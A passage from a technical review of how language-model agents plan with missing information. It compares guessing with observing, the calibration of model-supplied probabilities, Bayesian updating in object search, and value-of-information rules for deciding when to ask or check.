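The household results reverse those of Gong and colleagues, whose PDDL method easily beat direct choice on household games with o3-mini. Gong and colleagues used older models, and their games also required actions such as heating and slicing. The advantage of writing PDDL seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

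### Starting aggressively and turning cautious

Huang and colleagues also tried two hybrids on the navigation problems. The "fixed" hybrid starts aggressively and turns conservative after a set number of failures. The "free" hybrid lets the model choose whether to infer what is missing or plan towards a nearer subgoal.

When agents that wrote actions had priors, the fixed hybrid cut their failures from about 1.5 to between 1.0 and 1.1 per problem and added only 0.2 to 0.4 calls. A few wrong guesses are a sign that the floor plan is unusual, so it makes sense to stop guessing at that point.

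With PDDL and no priors, all three models used more calls under the mixed strategy than under either pure strategy, and failed more often than under the conservative one. DeepSeek needed 6.31 calls and failed 3.68 times, largely because it lost track of the agent's location even more often than before. Huang and colleagues say the number of failures before the switch can be adjusted, but they report neither the number they used nor results for any other.

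The free hybrid mostly chose to commit when it had priors. With Gemini writing actions, it averaged 2.47 calls and 2.47 attempts, so it never stopped at a subgoal to look around. Without priors, DeepSeek and Qwen were more careful, failing 1.1 to 1.2 times per problem instead of 2.6 to 3.1.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning When to Plan* that models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or not at all. With a fixed planning interval, Llama-3.3-70B did best at intermediate frequencies, both in a search through a partly hidden graph and in Crafter, a survival game. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often. Frequent planning can therefore do harm beyond the extra model calls, because each new plan may undo the progress of the last.

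After training on examples and then by trial and error, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B slightly outscored the untrained 70B model on Crafter and generated 85% fewer tokens.

### How expensive a failure has to be

Which strategy is better depends on the price of a failed attempt. Let k be the cost of a model call and f the cost of a failure. The call to make a new plan is already in the call count, so f covers only the other consequences, such as wasted time or damage. For Gemini writing actions on the navigation problems, the average costs are:

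conservative: 4.43k + 0.09f

aggressive, with priors: 2.51k + 1.51f

The aggressive agent makes 1.92 fewer calls but has 1.42 more failures, so it saves time overall if a failure wastes less than 1.92 / 1.42 = 1.35 times as long as a call takes. If a call takes five seconds, that limit is about seven seconds.

The same calculation gives these break-even prices for agents that write actions:

| Task | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
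|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, no priors | 0.05 calls | 0.29 calls | 0.32 calls |
| Navigation, with priors | 1.22 calls | 1.35 calls | 1.13 calls |
| Household | 1.25 calls | (ten problems only) | 0.88 calls |

Without priors, guessing is worthwhile only if the penalty for a failure is almost zero, but with priors or common sense, it is worthwhile until the penalty is equivalent to about one call. These figures vary somewhat by chance. In two repeat runs with DeepSeek, its break-even penalty with priors rose to 1.5 and 1.4 calls.

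The preferred strategy changes quickly around that point. The next table gives Gemini's total cost per problem, measured in calls:

| Cost of one failure | Conservative | Aggressive, with priors | Fixed hybrid, with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.43 | 2.51 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 4.48 | 3.27 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 4.52 | 4.02 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 5.53 | 5.08 |
| 10 | 5.33 | 17.61 | 13.80 |

The hybrid has the lowest cost of the three strategies only when a failure costs as much as 0.93 to 1.53 calls. The range is somewhat wider with DeepSeek and Qwen, starting at 0.52 calls for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Qwen, but it still ends at around 1.5. A builder who knows that failures cost less or more than this would do better with one of the pure strategies.

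Caution is more useful on longer routes, because they depend on more guesses. Averaged over the three models, the break-even point with priors was 1.6 calls when the coin was two moves away and 1.9 when it was three moves away. It was 0.6 for four moves and 1.0 for five or six, though only 28 of the problems had routes that long.

The calculation gives every call the same weight, which may make the aggressive agents look better than they are. Those agents wrote more per call, and Huang and colleagues could not count the models' hidden reasoning.

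### What a rejected move leaves out

Huang and colleagues describe the conservative methods as safer, but in their simulators a rejected action changes nothing. An agent that walks into a wall, for example, stays in the same room. Their experiments therefore measure how often agents fail, but estimating how much harm a failure does requires other evidence.

A small risk of damage is enough to reverse the result. If a call costs one cent and one failed action in a thousand breaks a $20 glass, the average failure costs two cents, as much as two calls. That is above every break-even price in the table, and dead ends raise the cost of failure further.

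According to *Revisable by Design*, once an agent has taken an action that it can compensate for but not undo, a better planner or model can't avoid the cost of compensating. The builder has to add ways to undo actions or delay the irreversible ones. An agent could therefore guess during the early, reversible part of a task but always observe before a permanent step. Neither hybrid does this, because one switches after failures and the other leaves the choice to the model.

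Counting rejections also doesn't measure how far an agent travels. Huang and colleagues report this for simple search programs on the same navigation problems, but not for the language models. A program that explored only known exits made 6.1 plans and took 7.2 actions on average. One that guessed the missing connections made 6.0 plans and took 13.6 actions. Even if the 13.6 includes its five or so rejected moves, the guessing program travelled further. For a robot, the extra travel could outweigh the benefit of fewer calls. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, treats when to replan as an open question and recommends counting wasted actions and reaction delays as well as successes.

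In some tasks, nothing rejects a wrong assumption. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports. Such an agent may accept a claim early and then search for evidence that fits it. With GPT-4o, later evidence invalidated 31.7% of the claims and other conclusions the agent had accepted. This share was 46.4% when the agent had to start from the least plausible of five hypotheses.

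Their remedy estimates how hard each conclusion would be to reverse and how likely later research is to expose it if it is wrong. It blocks conclusions that score badly on both, and if new evidence contradicts an accepted one, it withdraws everything that depended on it. This cut the 31.7% to 13.1% and increased running time by 14%. Across four models and two benchmarks, the agents also found 3.6 percentage points more of the expected insights. Because the system both prevents and repairs early commitments, the gain doesn't show how much prevention alone contributed.

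### Having information and committing to it

The 40% saving has a more basic problem. Only the aggressive agents received the priors, so they differed from the conservative agents both in what they knew and in how they planned. Gemini's results fill three of the four cells needed to separate the two:

| | No priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only on observed connections | 4.43 calls, 0.09 failures | Not tested |
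| Assumes missing connections | 3.68 calls, 2.69 failures | 2.51 calls, 1.51 failures |

Huang and colleagues withheld the priors because they count any use of unobserved information as commitment, even using it to choose which exit to try first. But if a robot takes a visible exit on a wrong hunch, its move isn't rejected, and it only explores the wrong room. A conservative agent with priors could therefore make fewer calls by exploring in a better order, and still almost never fail.

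Route lengths limit how many calls prior information alone could save. A conservative agent can't see a room's exits before entering, so it needs at least one call for each move, and the shortest routes average 3.09 moves. The aggressive agents with priors needed only 2.5 to 2.6 calls, so at least 0.5 to 0.6 of the 1.8 to 1.9 calls they saved must come from commitment. The rest might come from the information alone. If a conservative agent with priors averaged 3.09 calls without failing more often, the break-even penalty for a failure would fall from 1.1–1.4 calls to 0.3–0.4, and guessing would be worthwhile only when the penalty was very small.

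The household comparison is a little cleaner because both agents had the same common sense. But the conservative agent was instructed not to assume anything, which may have stopped it from using common sense to decide where to look.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of agent, giving both the same information. The agents answered questions that required a chain of searches, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. One kind chose each search after seeing the last result. The other planned every search in advance and replanned only if one failed.

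Across five question sets and four models, full plans always used fewer input tokens than working step by step, usually by a factor of two to three. Accuracy differed by less than four percentage points in 17 of the 20 comparisons. In the other three, Qwen3-235B scored 9.8 points higher step by step on one question set, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with full plans on two others, where the step-by-step agent often repeated a failed search word for word.

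This is good evidence that an agent can plan many steps at once without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence about assuming facts, because a later search in the plan could refer to "the result of step 2" without guessing what that result would be. The questions were also well defined, and Otani and colleagues think step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration.

Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, tested how often a robot arm should replan when it knows where every object is. They used GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick on four tasks. Replanning after a failed action led to more successful placements than never replanning in all 12 combinations of model and task. Replanning every two actions gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12, but only two of those results were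 statistically significant. The researchers conclude that frequent replanning brings no meaningful benefit. But 10 out of 12 would be surprising if frequent replanning made no difference, so a small benefit seems more likely. Since nothing was hidden, that benefit would come from correcting the models' mistakes and would not show whether a planner should guess at missing facts.

An experiment would settle the matter if it gave a conservative agent the same statistics and let it use them to choose among the exits it can see, but still forbade it to plan through a connection it hasn't observed. Huang and colleagues suggest testing such agents in future work. If this agent needed about 3.1 calls, most of the published reduction in calls would come from having the information, whereas a result of about 4.4 would mean the reduction came from committing to a route. The experiment should also count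 every move and make some wrong moves do lasting damage, so that the results include the harm done by failure.

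## Whether language models' guesses are reliable enough to plan on

In Huang and colleagues' navigation tests, guessing saved many model calls only when the agents had good statistics, and those statistics were exact. A household robot usually has to get its priors from a language model instead. How good those priors must be depends on how the planner uses them.

To decide which cupboard to open first, the robot mostly needs to rank them correctly by probability. Suppose it gives cupboards A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 when the true ones are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all three cost the same to open, it still searches them in the best order. But with the earlier costs of 10, 3 and 5, it starts with A instead of B, which raises the average search cost from 11 to 12.5.

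The robot needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether to check. In the earlier example, the penalty is 20 for a wrong reach and 4 for a check, so the robot should check when its confidence is below a threshold of 80%. If an assumption is right 70% of the time, acting on it carries an average penalty of 6, so checking is better. But if the language model's estimate is 95%, the robot calculates an expected penalty of only 1 and reaches without checking, and its average penalty is 2 higher than if it had checked. If the penalty for a wrong reach is 200, the threshold is 98%, and the robot checks whether the estimate is 70% or 95%. Overconfidence therefore changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the true probability and the estimate.

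The robot also has to revise its probabilities correctly after each observation. A model can rank places well and still be bad at the other two.

### Which room, and what lies nearby

Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, used language models as a source of two kinds of common sense. Their system, CoCo-TAMP, asks GPT-4o multiple-choice questions, such as whether a toaster is in the kitchen, bathroom, living room or garage. It uses the probabilities GPT-4o assigns to the answer letters as its prior for which room the object is in, and sets its prior for the surfaces in each room the same way.

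CoCo-TAMP also assumes that similar objects are likely to be in the same room. A language model writes three sentences about the uses of each object, and an embedding model converts them into a list of numbers. Comparing two lists gives a similarity s between −1 and 1. If s is positive and there are R rooms, CoCo-TAMP sets the chance that both objects are in the same room at s + (1 − s)/R. For example, if there are four rooms and s is 0.6 for an apple and a banana, a robot with no idea where the apple is would give the kitchen a probability of about 0.7 after seeing the banana there. The system skips this step for objects that, according to GPT-4o, are likely to be found all over a house, such as light switches. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because s is not based on how often two objects actually share a room.

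Kim and colleagues tested six layouts with 50 simulated homes each, placing objects according to a dataset of common-sense arrangements. The baseline started with equal probabilities and did not update them based on other objects. Using both kinds of common sense cut planning and execution time by 62.7% on average. The table shows how many seconds longer each method took than the fastest one.

| Layout | Baseline | Location prior only | Similar objects only | Both |
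|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rooms, 8 surfaces | 633 | 99 | 121 | 0 |
| 4 rooms, 16 surfaces | 715 | 170 | 70 | 0 |
| 6 rooms, 12 surfaces | 1,205 | 248 | 185 | 0 |
| 6 rooms, 24 surfaces | 1,994 | 1,213 | 355 | 0 |
| 8 rooms, 16 surfaces | 1,565 | 134 | 399 | 0 |
| 8 rooms, 32 surfaces | 3,018 | 1,925 | 0 | 51 |

Either kind of guess alone beat the baseline in every layout. The location prior was much less useful in the two layouts with the most surfaces, although the margins of error there are wide. On a real robot that had to move an apple, the baseline took 365 seconds, the similarity rule alone took 112, and both together took 100. The similarity rule produced most of the reduction in time, and the experimenters had added a banana and a screwdriver to test it.

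Language models seem to be worse at guessing where objects are within a room than at guessing which objects are there. Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, had Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B generate layouts for four types of room and compared them with scans of real ones. The models were fairly good at ranking which objects appear in each type of room, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match). Miura then calculated how much of a room a robot would have to search using the generated positions. Qwen's positions saved only 14% to 32% as much searching as positions from real rooms did, and Gemma's saved 10% to 23% as much. Smoothing both the generated and the real positions raised these shares, but they stayed below 60%.

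### Asking for probabilities, and choosing how to ask

Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash how likely each container in a home was to hold the target object. A planner combined the answers with travel distances to choose where to search, much as Arnob and colleagues' "find" action does. In one alternative, the language model chose the next container itself. In the other, the robot always went to the nearest unsearched one. These are the average travel costs over 150 simulated homes:

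| Method | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, detailed prompt A | 242.4 | 224.7 |
| Probabilities, detailed prompt B | 252.1 | 215.6 |
| Probabilities, bare question | 263.9 | 266.2 |
| Model chooses the container | 274.9 | 233.4 |
| Nearest container first (no model) | 354.3 | 354.3 |

Every method that used a language model beat the nearest-first search, by 22% to 39%. With GPT-5 Mini, asking for probabilities always worked better than letting the model choose. With Gemini, this was true only when the prompt described the home. Without the description, asking for probabilities did 14% worse than letting the model choose. Prompts A and B are two wordings of the same request, and each model did better with a different one.

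Paudel and colleagues have the robot replay past searches to compare prompts, because trying each prompt in turn would take many poor searches. Suppose the robot opened A and then found the mug in B. If another prompt would have sent it to C first and then to B, the robot can calculate the length of that route without walking it. The calculation assumes that the mug was not in C, so it may overestimate the route's length. The robot then uses both the calculated and the real lengths to choose a prompt for the next home.

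The researchers compared replay with a standard trial-and-error rule that learns only from the method in use. With all nine methods in the table to choose from, replay lowered the average cost over 100 searches by 6.5% and the total excess over always using the best method by 33.8%. In five searches in one apartment, a real robot travelled an average of 15.2 metres with replay and 17.0 without it.

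Replay favors prompts that lead to short searches. It doesn't check whether objects given a 70% chance of being in a place are found there 70% of the time, so the winning prompt could be badly calibrated.

### Stated confidence and how often it is right

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the truth. It groups guesses by their stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share that were right in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model has made 100 guesses about where things are:

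| Stated confidence | Guesses | Right | Gap | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0.05 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 9 (45%) | 0.35 | 50% |
| 95% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 0.25 | 70% |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.23.

The last column comes from isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with the success rate of past guesses. The only constraint is that a higher stated confidence can't get a lower corrected one. The guesses at 80% did worse than those at 60%, so the method merges the two groups and corrects both to 50%, because 20 of their 40 guesses were right. When the model next states 95%, the planner uses 70% and makes the check.

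Ding and colleagues applied this correction to Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, after fitting it on separate questions. The error fell from 0.618 to 0.029. The original confidence figures differed from accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points, which makes them useless for deciding when to check. But a low error doesn't show that the figures separate right guesses from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B answered 22.6% of the test questions correctly from memory, so a confidence of 22.6% on every question would also give an error close to zero. Isotonic regression can't fix a bad ranking of guesses, because it never reverses their order.

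Some newer models do much better without correction. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and picking one of four answers at random while stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tested. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

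Strong models can still be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. If a robot were as overconfident about cupboards as GPT-5.6 Sol was in that test, it would skip the check in Tang and colleagues' simulation, where the threshold was 95%, and lose 18 points on average to save 5.

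None of these tests covered the locations of household objects. The closest questions are the "unknowable" ones in ConfidenceBench, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on these but were right more often, and a robot that was underconfident in this way would check too much. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) covers robots looking for objects, and found that how the model was asked strongly affected calibration even when recognition accuracy was similar. However, that result applies to recognizing the target, not to predicting which cupboard holds it.

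A robot can collect its own calibration data, because every cupboard it opens shows whether a guess was right. Suppose it has acted on 20 guesses to which the model assigned a 95% probability. The chance that at least four were wrong is 89% if such guesses are right 70% of the time, but only 2% if they are right 95% of the time. A small log is much less informative when mistakes are so serious that the robot must distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%, since all 20 guesses will probably be right in either case.

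### Confidence in answers the model thought of itself

The probabilities in BeliefAct, which Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote and revised, were often badly overconfident. Li and colleagues compared them with the true state of the simulation on six tasks. The table shows how often the leading answer was wrong when the model gave it a probability of at least 80%, counting only rounds after the first relevant evidence. The Brier scores here add up the errors for all possible answers, so they aren't comparable with those from ConfidenceBench.

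| What the robot had to work out | Confident answers that were wrong | Brier score | Score for equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to sort the food | 57% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Which meal was intended | 23% | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| What an unseen helper would deliver | 66% | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| Which storage spot was unsafe | 0% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| What a visitor was doing | 65% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| What made a housemate act | 32% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

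On four of the six tasks, giving every answer the same probability would have scored better than the model's guesses. The percentages may exaggerate the problem, because an answer counts again in every round the model keeps it, and a robot with a wrong belief probably takes more rounds to finish.

The storage task had only three possible answers. On the helper task, where the model had to think of the possibilities itself, the right answer was on its list only 26% of the time before the first evidence arrived. But missing answers can't explain all the errors, because the right rule for sorting food was on the list 92% of the time and more than half of the confident answers were still wrong.

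For object search, Li and colleagues report only how often the true room was still on the list before the robot saw the object. It was there in 81% to 88% of rounds, compared with 38% to 50% for the method that listed location probabilities. A model can score well on this by listing many rooms, so the result doesn't measure calibration. Li and colleagues treat the numbers as relative rankings.

### Statistics that become facts

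Language models can also misuse probabilities they are given. Huang and colleagues report that their aggressive PDDL writers treated the supplied statistics nearly as facts. When the models had the statistics, they took more of the unobserved connections in their problem files from those statistics, especially from the ones with high percentages.

Part of this comes from the format. Ordinary PDDL can't express a probability such as 84%, so the model must either include a connection or leave it out, and these agents had instructions to fill in whatever was missing. If a route needs one connection with a probability of 84% and another with 86%, and the two are independent, the route exists only 72% of the time, but the planner treats both connections as certain. Favoring the likelier connections is also sensible, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the models trusted the statistics too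 much. Supplying wrong statistics would test this, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the harm from inaccurate priors.

Ding and colleagues measured how errors in the stated probabilities affect performance on a task where Qwen3-8B must load a file of unknown format. With probabilities from a trained predictor, the model earned an average reward of 0.269. Swapping the right and wrong options in 40% of the predictions cut this to 0.251, the same as giving every format equal probability. When the predictor put 95% on a wrong option, the reward fell to 0.203. The model still got 94% of the answers right, but it ran its code 2.3 times per task instead of 1.5. Ding and colleagues write that noisy predictors still help, but their agent trained without any stated probabilities earned 0.259, more than the 0.251 earned with noisy ones.

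### Revising a guess after looking

BeliefAct's probabilities improved with evidence. In 56 episodes where Li and colleagues could compare probabilities before and after the first relevant observation, the average probability given to the true answer rose from 0.25 to 0.40, and the share of episodes in which the leading answer was right rose from 21% to 44%.

A model should also reach the same belief regardless of how the evidence is arranged. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this by moving a finding to different positions in the prompt, and by checking whether the effect of two findings together matched their separate effects. It found that models that forecast well overall were not necessarily consistent. The paper used scientific evidence, but the requirement also applies to a robot that finds two cupboards empty, since its belief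 should not depend on which one it opened first.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o update the probabilities of object locations itself. They gave it the current belief, the place the robot had just inspected, how much of that place was visible and what was there. Starting from equal probabilities, this method took longer in all six layouts than Bayes' rule with the similarity rule. Kim and colleagues write that it was also slower than the baseline, but their results show it was faster in every layout, probably because the baseline ignored other objects.

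The difference was more serious when the objects were placed at random, which made common sense misleading. The versions that updated with Bayes' rule always finished, but those that updated with GPT-4o exceeded the limit of 100 new plans in three of five trials.

Bayes' rule lets the robot recover from a bad prior because each failed search lowers the probability that the object is in the place searched. CoCo-TAMP assumes that its detector misses a visible object 1% of the time. If the prior probability that the apple is in the kitchen is 90% and the robot sees the whole kitchen without finding it, that probability falls to about 8%. If the robot sees only half the kitchen, the probability falls to 82%, so it has good reason to look at the rest. GPT-4o had the same information about visibility, but nothing forced it to lower the probability by the right amount.

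## Whether language models weigh the cost of looking

An agent with good probability estimates still has to compare the benefit of looking with its cost. POMDP planners do this by calculation, but many agents rely on a language model to decide whether to look. One way to test such a model is to vary the cost of looking and see whether the model looks more often when the cost is low.

### Three boxes and a stated price

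Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on their one-prize version of Pandora's problem, where each check multiplies the eventual reward by γ. They generated 100 games with three boxes each and set γ to a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1. They always gave the model γ, but gave it the boxes' probabilities only in some runs.

| Qwen3-8B | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, written reasoning off | 11% | 0.441 |
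| No probabilities, written reasoning on | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities given, written reasoning off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities given, written reasoning on | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

With written reasoning on, supplying the probabilities raised the share of optimal games from 23% to 94%. Without them, even a perfect player would often depart from the best policy, because it couldn't tell which box was most likely. The lower share therefore doesn't mean the model was weighing costs badly. A perfect player who treated the boxes as equally likely would average about 0.50, not far above Qwen3-8B's 0.476. In one published example with γ = 0.2, the model assumed equal probabilities and correctly calculated that guessing was worth 0.333 and checking first only 0.133.

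The better evidence comes from the runs where Qwen3-8B had the probabilities but couldn't reason in writing, because it played only 20% of those games optimally. In one game, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 and γ was 0.2, so the model should have guessed the second box at once, which is worth 0.68 on average. Instead, it checked the first box, then the second, and guessed the third, a plan worth about 0.05 on average. So the model could weigh the cost of a check as long as it could work through the calculation in writing.

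### Paying for a document or a test

The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. For each of 1,000 PopQA questions, with γ between 0.1 and 0.65, the model could answer from memory or retrieve a document first. It earned 0.226 by always answering from memory, 0.213 by always retrieving, and 0.283 when it chose for itself. It earned 0.293 when it also received a corrected estimate of its chance of being right.

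A rule that considered only the penalty for retrieving, and retrieved whenever γ was above 0.39, would earn about 0.26. The unaided model did better than that, so its choices must have depended partly on which questions it could answer. But the penalty had only a weak effect on those choices. The model tended to answer when it could produce a plausible answer and to retrieve otherwise. With the estimate, it retrieved much more often when the penalty was small. Ding and colleagues don't report a significance test for this task, and a difference of 0.01 could be due to chance.

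In the file-reading task, the model could run its code immediately or first test any of the three unknown parts of the format. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, raised the model's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, or to 0.268 if the model also received probabilities based on the file's name.

The trained model without probabilities always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, no matter how much tests and code runs reduced the reward, though it averaged only 2.13 tests per task. Whether it makes sense to test first depends on how much running the code reduces the reward. Suppose a test multiplies the reward by 0.8, the model's best guess at the whole format is right 30% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a failed run. The first two columns of figures below show the expected reward from each plan under these assumptions. The last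 column shows how much Ding and colleagues' trained model gained from having the probabilities.

| One run costs as much as | Three tests, then run | Run first, test if it fails | Measured gain from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a test | 0.46 | 0.56 | +0.022 |
| One test | 0.41 | 0.47 | +0.012 |
| Two tests | 0.33 | 0.34 | +0.003 |
| Four tests | 0.21 | 0.18 | −0.001 |

The measured gain is largest where running first has the biggest advantage, and only the gains in the top two rows are statistically significant. When the penalty for a failed run equals that for four tests, always testing first is a good strategy, and providing the probabilities adds nothing. The model without probabilities was trained on the same file names and formats and on all four penalty levels, but it still followed one strategy at all four.

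### From three boxes to a kitchen

Qwen3-8B's success with the boxes seems to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that their planner did worst when GPT-4.1 received the planner's weighted guesses and chose the actions. The two experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has tested those differences separately.

One likely cause is that GPT-4.1, unlike reasoning models, was not trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3-8B also played badly with its reasoning turned off, so an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons may weigh costs better than a much larger one that doesn't.

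The size of the problem probably matters too. The calculation for three boxes fits in a few lines, but Tang and colleagues' robot had to find and move as many as eight objects. If each of just four hidden objects could be in any of three places, there would be 81 possible arrangements. Larger problems also require more decisions, which creates more chances for error. A model that made each decision correctly 94% of the time would make 30 decisions without an error only 16% of the time, although many errors in a kitchen can be corrected.

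The prompt explains less, since a fuller description of the task helped Tang and colleagues' other GPT-4.1 agents but still left them well behind the planner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that problems with several related unknowns may need stronger reasoning than the problems they studied. Testing Qwen3-8B with ten boxes, or GPT-4.1 with three, would help separate these explanations.

### Informative questions and better decisions

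An agent that can choose among many questions needs a way to compare them. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) scored questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. They used a cooperative version of Battleship in which one player, the Captain, has up to 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board. The Captain can also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner, the Spotter, who sees the whole board.

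If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the chance that the Spotter gets it wrong, then

expected information = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. With ε = 0.1, a question that is equally likely to get either answer is worth 0.53 bits, the most possible. A question with a 10% chance of a yes is worth 0.21, and one whose answer the Captain could already work out is worth nothing. To estimate p, a program samples boards that fit what the Captain knows and answers the question for each one.

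Grand and colleagues found that Llama-4-Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. Having each model suggest several questions and picking the most informative cut these figures to 0.2% and 1.2%. But the better questions raised the models' shooting accuracy by only 0.021 to 0.026 on the F1 score, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

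The models were getting better answers but not using them well, so two more rules were added. The first has the model fire at the square most likely to contain a ship, given all the answers so far. The second has it ask a question only if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the question is higher than the chance of a hit now. If the best square has a 40% chance now, the model would ask a question expected to raise this to 45%, but not one expected to raise it to only 42%. With all three rules, Llama-4-Scout's F1 score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782.

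Grand and colleagues also recorded 126 games between pairs of people, with 42 participants in all. On the same boards, Llama-4-Scout beat the human players 8% of the time by itself and 82% of the time with the three rules. GPT-5 scored 0.716 unaided and gained little from the rules for questions and shots, so it may already have been doing something similar. The full set of rules was too expensive to test on GPT-5.

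The cupboard example shows that a question can give more information without leading to a better decision. Suppose the mug has a 0.5 probability of being in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C, and the robot may reach into only one cupboard. If answers are always right, asking whether the mug is in A gives 1 bit of information on average, and asking whether it is in B gives 0.88. Yet either question raises the chance of choosing the right cupboard from 50% to 80%. Asking whether the mug is blue might also give 1 bit, but it wouldn't help the robot choose.

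GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions per game, while the weaker models used nearly all 15. The number of questions didn't affect the score, so these counts provide little evidence of whether the models weighed the cost of asking, and GPT-5's restraint doesn't show that it did. Spreading the questions out did make sense, because players could aim a question better once some shots had landed.

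### Training a model to stop

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognize when they have enough information. Their main test was medical diagnosis, with GPT-4o simulating conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each answer, they measured how often another model, Llama-3.1-8B, could give the right diagnosis from the conversation so far.

Liu and colleagues looked for points where a single answer raised the success rate by at least 50%, and labelled those conversations "stop". They then copied each conversation, replaced the last question and answer with a pair that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled the copy "continue". Both versions have the same number of questions, so a model can't use the count to tell them apart. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the labels and explanations.

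The model trained with the new method stopped at better moments than the original model or one trained on ordinary examples. The original rarely stopped, no matter how much it had found out, and ordinary training mostly taught the model to stop when the conversation got long. On skin conditions, which the training hadn't covered, the new method's advantage was smaller, but the other two models did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to decide when to stop reasoning about mathematics problems, and it solved more of the AIME 2025 competition problems while writing less.

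It is less clear that the written explanations helped. Liu and colleagues tested the diagnosis model on 102 conversations from matched pairs. The version trained without explanations made the right choice 84.9% of the time, and the full version 66.3%. They argue that explanations produce a better internal representation, because a simple classifier trained on the full version's internal activity was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the version without explanations. But the classifier's test set was small, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

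The labels also depend only on the success rate, not on the cost of each question, so the training gives the model no reason to stop earlier when the next step is a biopsy than when it is a question about headaches. The method teaches a model to recognize when it has enough evidence, which is only part of deciding whether more evidence is worth getting.

### Charging for a person's time

Asking someone a question is an information action that mostly burdens the person who answers. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each question a penalty c and applies Howard's formula. The language model estimates how likely each possible answer is and how each would change its beliefs. A program then calculates how much each question is expected to improve the final decision, subtracts c, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive.

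The reward for a correct decision sets the stakes. In two of the tasks, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In one example with c = 0.05, the program stopped the animal game after eight questions, while a rule that waited for 90% confidence asked 17. In the diagnosis task, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the program asked 13.

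Dong and colleagues compared the program with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a chosen level of confidence. They tuned these methods separately for each cost. The table gives Gemini-2.5-Flash's combined results on the two guessing tasks. The published figures are consistent with a score that adds the results of ten animal games to that of one diagnosis, so a perfect score would be 20 before subtracting costs.

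| Price of a question | Value-of-information program | Best tuned alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

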